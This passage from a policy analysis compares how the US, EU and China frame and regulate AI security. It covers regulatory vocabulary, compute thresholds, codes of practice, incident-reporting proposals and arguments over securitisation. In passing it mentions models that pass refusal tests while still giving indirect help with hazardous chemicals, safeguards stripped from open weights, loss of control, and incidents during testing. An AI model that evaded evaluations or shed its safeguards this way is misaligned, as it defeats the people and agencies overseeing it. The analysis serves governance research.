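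Within securitisation theory, the June letter fits Bigo's emphasis on routine better than the requirement of a consenting audience. Bigo's version also explains why CAISI tested models under both presidents, but it doesn't easily explain the speed of the June decision.

Evidence from outside the United States gives some support to Foucault's concept of the dispositif, in which existing instruments have an influence of their own. Schwab and colleagues found 144 bodies governing general-purpose AI, nearly four in five of which existed before they took on that task. Their inherited rules limit what they notice. A financial supervisor can question a licensed bank about its AI, but an AI failure that causes no suspicious transaction, data breach or service outage may not trigger any reporting duty. This evidence is weaker than it looks because most governments give new tasks to existing ministries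 whatever the subject.

The cases best fit a fairly modest explanation. New capabilities prompted officials to act, existing legal powers largely determined what they could regulate, and rivalry made foreign access a more attractive target. Political leaders then decided whether to use those powers. The EU's compute threshold is the main difficulty for this explanation, because product law had no equivalent and legislators had to create one. The explanation was also developed after the events, from about ten cases chosen for their interest, so it could easily fit them better than it would fit others.

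### Three claims inside structural incommensurability

Guo and Zhang argue that governments use the same words for different objects. They make three claims: the words differ in meaning, the rules apply to different units, and regimes cannot coordinate through technical adjustments. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a government could accept either of the first two and still coordinate with others.

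**The words differ in meaning.** This is partly true, but meanings can also differ between professional communities within a single country. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting AI systems, lists clarifying the language as one of its five strategic priorities because these communities lack enough common ground when they discuss "AI security".

Governments also describe AI in similar ways. Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, studied 31 documents from 2015 to 2023 (11 American, 11 Chinese and nine European). Their subject was ontological security, which is a state's sense of having a stable identity rather than its physical survival. Two researchers each coded half the documents for how the texts describe AI and its relationship with people.

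Schmid and colleagues found that all three governments present AI as a tool for meeting people's needs, treat its risks as manageable, and regard it as a military or geopolitical capability. A Chinese report describes AI as a potential "super assistant", and an American one warns that avoiding AI because of possible harms could be "just as problematic" as the harms. The governments also propose similar remedies, with much attention to reliability, explanations and human control.

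Schmid and colleagues find that the EU documents put more weight on human oversight and civil liberties, the Chinese ones on technical flaws that affect IT security, and the American ones on explanations that help operators understand a system's decisions. They conclude that a shared understanding of how people and AI interact still offers some common ground.

This evidence counts against the idea that each government imagines an entirely different thing, but it has two limits. Only one of the 31 documents, a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, dates from 2023, so the study mostly covers policy from before ChatGPT. Governments that all consider AI risk manageable may still manage it through different rules.

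Siddiqui and colleagues compared more recent texts and looked at specific dangers. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, including company papers, with 30 from China and 14 from the United States. They left out international declarations because these address foreign audiences. Two researchers rated each area of overlap as strong, moderate or weak and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing |
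|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency to users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Robustness, bias, explainability, dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity | External audits, licensing and registration, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, control of inputs, liability, pilots |

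The regimes overlap more in the risks they identify than in how they govern them. China and the United States, for example, both worry that AI could help people use dangerous chemicals, but they treat this risk differently. A Chinese state-linked institute tested whether models would give information about hazardous chemicals and classified this under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order called for an assessment of how much more an AI system would help somebody build a chemical weapon than the internet already does. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing direct questions and still give useful help in less obvious ways.

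The International AI Safety Report of 2025 gives another reason to think that governments face some common dangers. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, describes it as the work of 96 experts, with a note from their chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the rapid pace of progress. The report discusses loss of control without relying on any country's legal categories. Officials can refer to its scientific description when their own terms differ, although it is not a regulatory standard.

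**The rules attach to different units.** The table supports this, especially for the EU's product rules and China's service rules. *Bounding the Black Box* similarly argues that Chinese risk classification depends mainly on a system's capacity to shape political discourse, not on its potential harm to individual rights.

But units overlap between regimes and vary within them. The EU regulates products, models and, through its platform law, services. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied to large developers of frontier models since January 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that both this law and the EU's Code of Practice require developers to set out how they manage the risks of their models. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), New York has passed a law whose text is nearly identical to California's.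 A developer may therefore face similar demands in California and the EU, even though Guo and Zhang assign the United States and the EU different objects.

Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that California's "catastrophic risk" has no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. Two regimes can therefore regulate the same model but require reports about different events.

In the middle-power study, 17 jurisdictions define general-purpose AI, and 15 of them rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. Schwab and colleagues argue that these definitions are harder to align than a threshold or a register, because governments could negotiate over a threshold or a register but have nothing comparable to adjust when coverage depends on whether a description fits.

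The claim that coordination is impossible has the weakest evidence. Siddiqui and colleagues note that American and Chinese negotiators agreed to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. The negotiators did not first have to agree on a general definition of AI safety. They needed to agree on only one question, where a mistake could have been fatal to both countries.

Companies have also worked across regimes. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies, including several large American ones, were among the first signatories of the EU's Code of Practice. The companies signed even though the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

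The companies that signed the code had good commercial reasons to do so, since signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Their signatures show that a company built under one regime can meet the terms of another, but they don't oblige an American agency to accept a European evaluation. No major Chinese developer appears on the European Commission's list of signatories, so the code is not evidence about the widest gap between regimes.

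The disagreements of autumn 2026 were also mostly about whether to have common rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Finland and Norway had proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, with support from 20 other countries and the EU. The US government opposed international regulation because it might slow innovation. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Brussels hoped for a global deal after the American midterm elections. European officials evidently think that political will matters more than institutional structure, since a new political majority would help little if the obstacle lay in the structure of every institution.

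Guo and Zhang's claim is more convincing if it concerns mutual recognition. The testing institutes' joint guidance does not oblige any member to accept another's results, and a Chinese filing number is of no use to an EU inspector. For mutual recognition, governments would have to agree on which risks to test, how to measure them and which laboratories to trust. That would be hard even for tests of whether a model helps with chemical weapons, and it may be impossible for tests of political content.

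### Is security framing desirable?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour risk management over threat-based framing. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) is more worried that security arguments will be used to prevent regulation altogether. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and argues that this belief depends on three assumptions.

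- A temporary lead must last. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
- Regulation must slow innovation substantially. Abiri argues that clear rules can attract investment and reduce uncertainty, relying partly on research about environmental law.
- Racing ahead must make a country safer. Abiri answers that deregulation would help adversaries spread disinformation, make biological weapons easier to build, and encourage governments to deploy systems they cannot control.

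The argument fits the politics of 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that was dropped from the final legislation. Its weakest step is the comparison with environmental rules, because a factory that installs a filter is not competing with a foreign military. The events of June 2026 also complicate it, because the Trump administration used a security argument to impose a drastic restriction on an American company. A security argument can evidently justify both too little oversight and an abrupt intervention, and in both cases officials avoid writing a general law.

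In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025), Leicht disputed the common belief that national security agencies would inevitably take over AI. Leicht argued that commercial competition was already producing better models, private investors were paying for them, and there was little political support for a costly government takeover. Leicht also suspected that some predictions of a takeover served the people who made them. An established developer could gain protection from new competitors, a defence contractor could win business, and a safety advocate could find a message that Republicans would accept. Other organisations would then adapt to the expected trend and help bring it about.

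Leicht gave five reasons for caution. Security classification weakens public oversight and expert criticism, and it is hard to undo. It could also increase the risk of conflict, damage a successful industry, and encourage the military competition that leads to unsafe shortcuts. The secrecy of 2026 supports the warning about oversight. Some measures, including the June controls, have been easier to undo than Leicht feared, but Lutnick's letter set a precedent that a later official could follow.

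The self-fulfilling prophecy is harder to test. The renaming of Britain's institute looks like an adaptation to political fashion, but the American measures of 2026 followed the release of models with serious cyber abilities. Leicht had accepted that an outside shock could overcome the barriers, and by August 2026 considered further securitisation unavoidable in *Locked Down*, because the threats were real and governments would not leave such powerful systems in private hands.

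In the later essay, Leicht therefore wants the resulting power shared between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies. Open models make this harder. Anthropic could satisfy officials with a classifier that blocked dangerous requests to Fable 5, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove such safeguards. Leicht also fears that a government could use its own advanced AI to monitor competitors and keep control permanently. That is a strong reason to set up the checks before the powers grow, but that would work only if a divided Congress can act sooner than the security agencies.

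Ortega, of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, offers a more detailed proposal, based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a model to the public, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could help contain the damage, investigate the model and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

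Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help an ordinary programmer attack a power grid. If a customer then gets it to produce a working attack in a test environment, the developer would have to report this even though no power station was harmed. The definition covers near misses, which a rule based on actual damage would not. It also depends on the quality of the developer's original argument, since an event would not have to be reported if the developer had made no claim for it to weaken.

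Ortega's proposal uses the language of national security, but most of its measures are forms of risk management. It gives an agency substantial powers through a public law, which would address many objections to the June letter. Its main weakness is that it covers only models already released to the public, whereas the most alarming incidents of July 2026 happened during testing. Ortega concedes that the same safety argument could be extended to internal use. The proposal also deliberately leaves out bias and other less extreme harms, so it could complement a law like the EU's but not replace it.

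An ordinary state law in California already gives developers 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A government can therefore require fast reporting without treating AI as a matter of national survival. The security framing would add most where investigators need classified intelligence or where publishing the details would help an attacker.

### The case for speaking of humanity

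Some advocates present AI as a threat to everyone, hoping to avoid a national race. If this macrosecuritisation succeeds, it could justify an international body, joint limits on development, or a pause that no government would accept alone. Sears's work on great-power rivalry suggests that this may backfire, because governments tend to treat a common danger as a question of national survival. On this view, scientists who describe superintelligence as enormously powerful may persuade a president to build it before rival countries do.

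Critics of this argument think it overstates the effect of language. A model that can break into foreign computers has obvious military value whether or not a scientist has warned about extinction, and companies have commercial reasons to build it. Restrained language would not remove these incentives, and it might leave the national security argument as the only one that politicians hear.

The recent record doesn't clearly support either view. American policy in 2026 is close to what Sears would expect, but 22 countries have backed an international monitoring body, and China's foreign ministry has urged cooperation to keep AI under control. Such declarations require little of the governments that make them. Allowing inspections of its own developers would be much stronger evidence that a government had accepted humanity as the thing to protect, and neither Washington nor Beijing has offered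 them.
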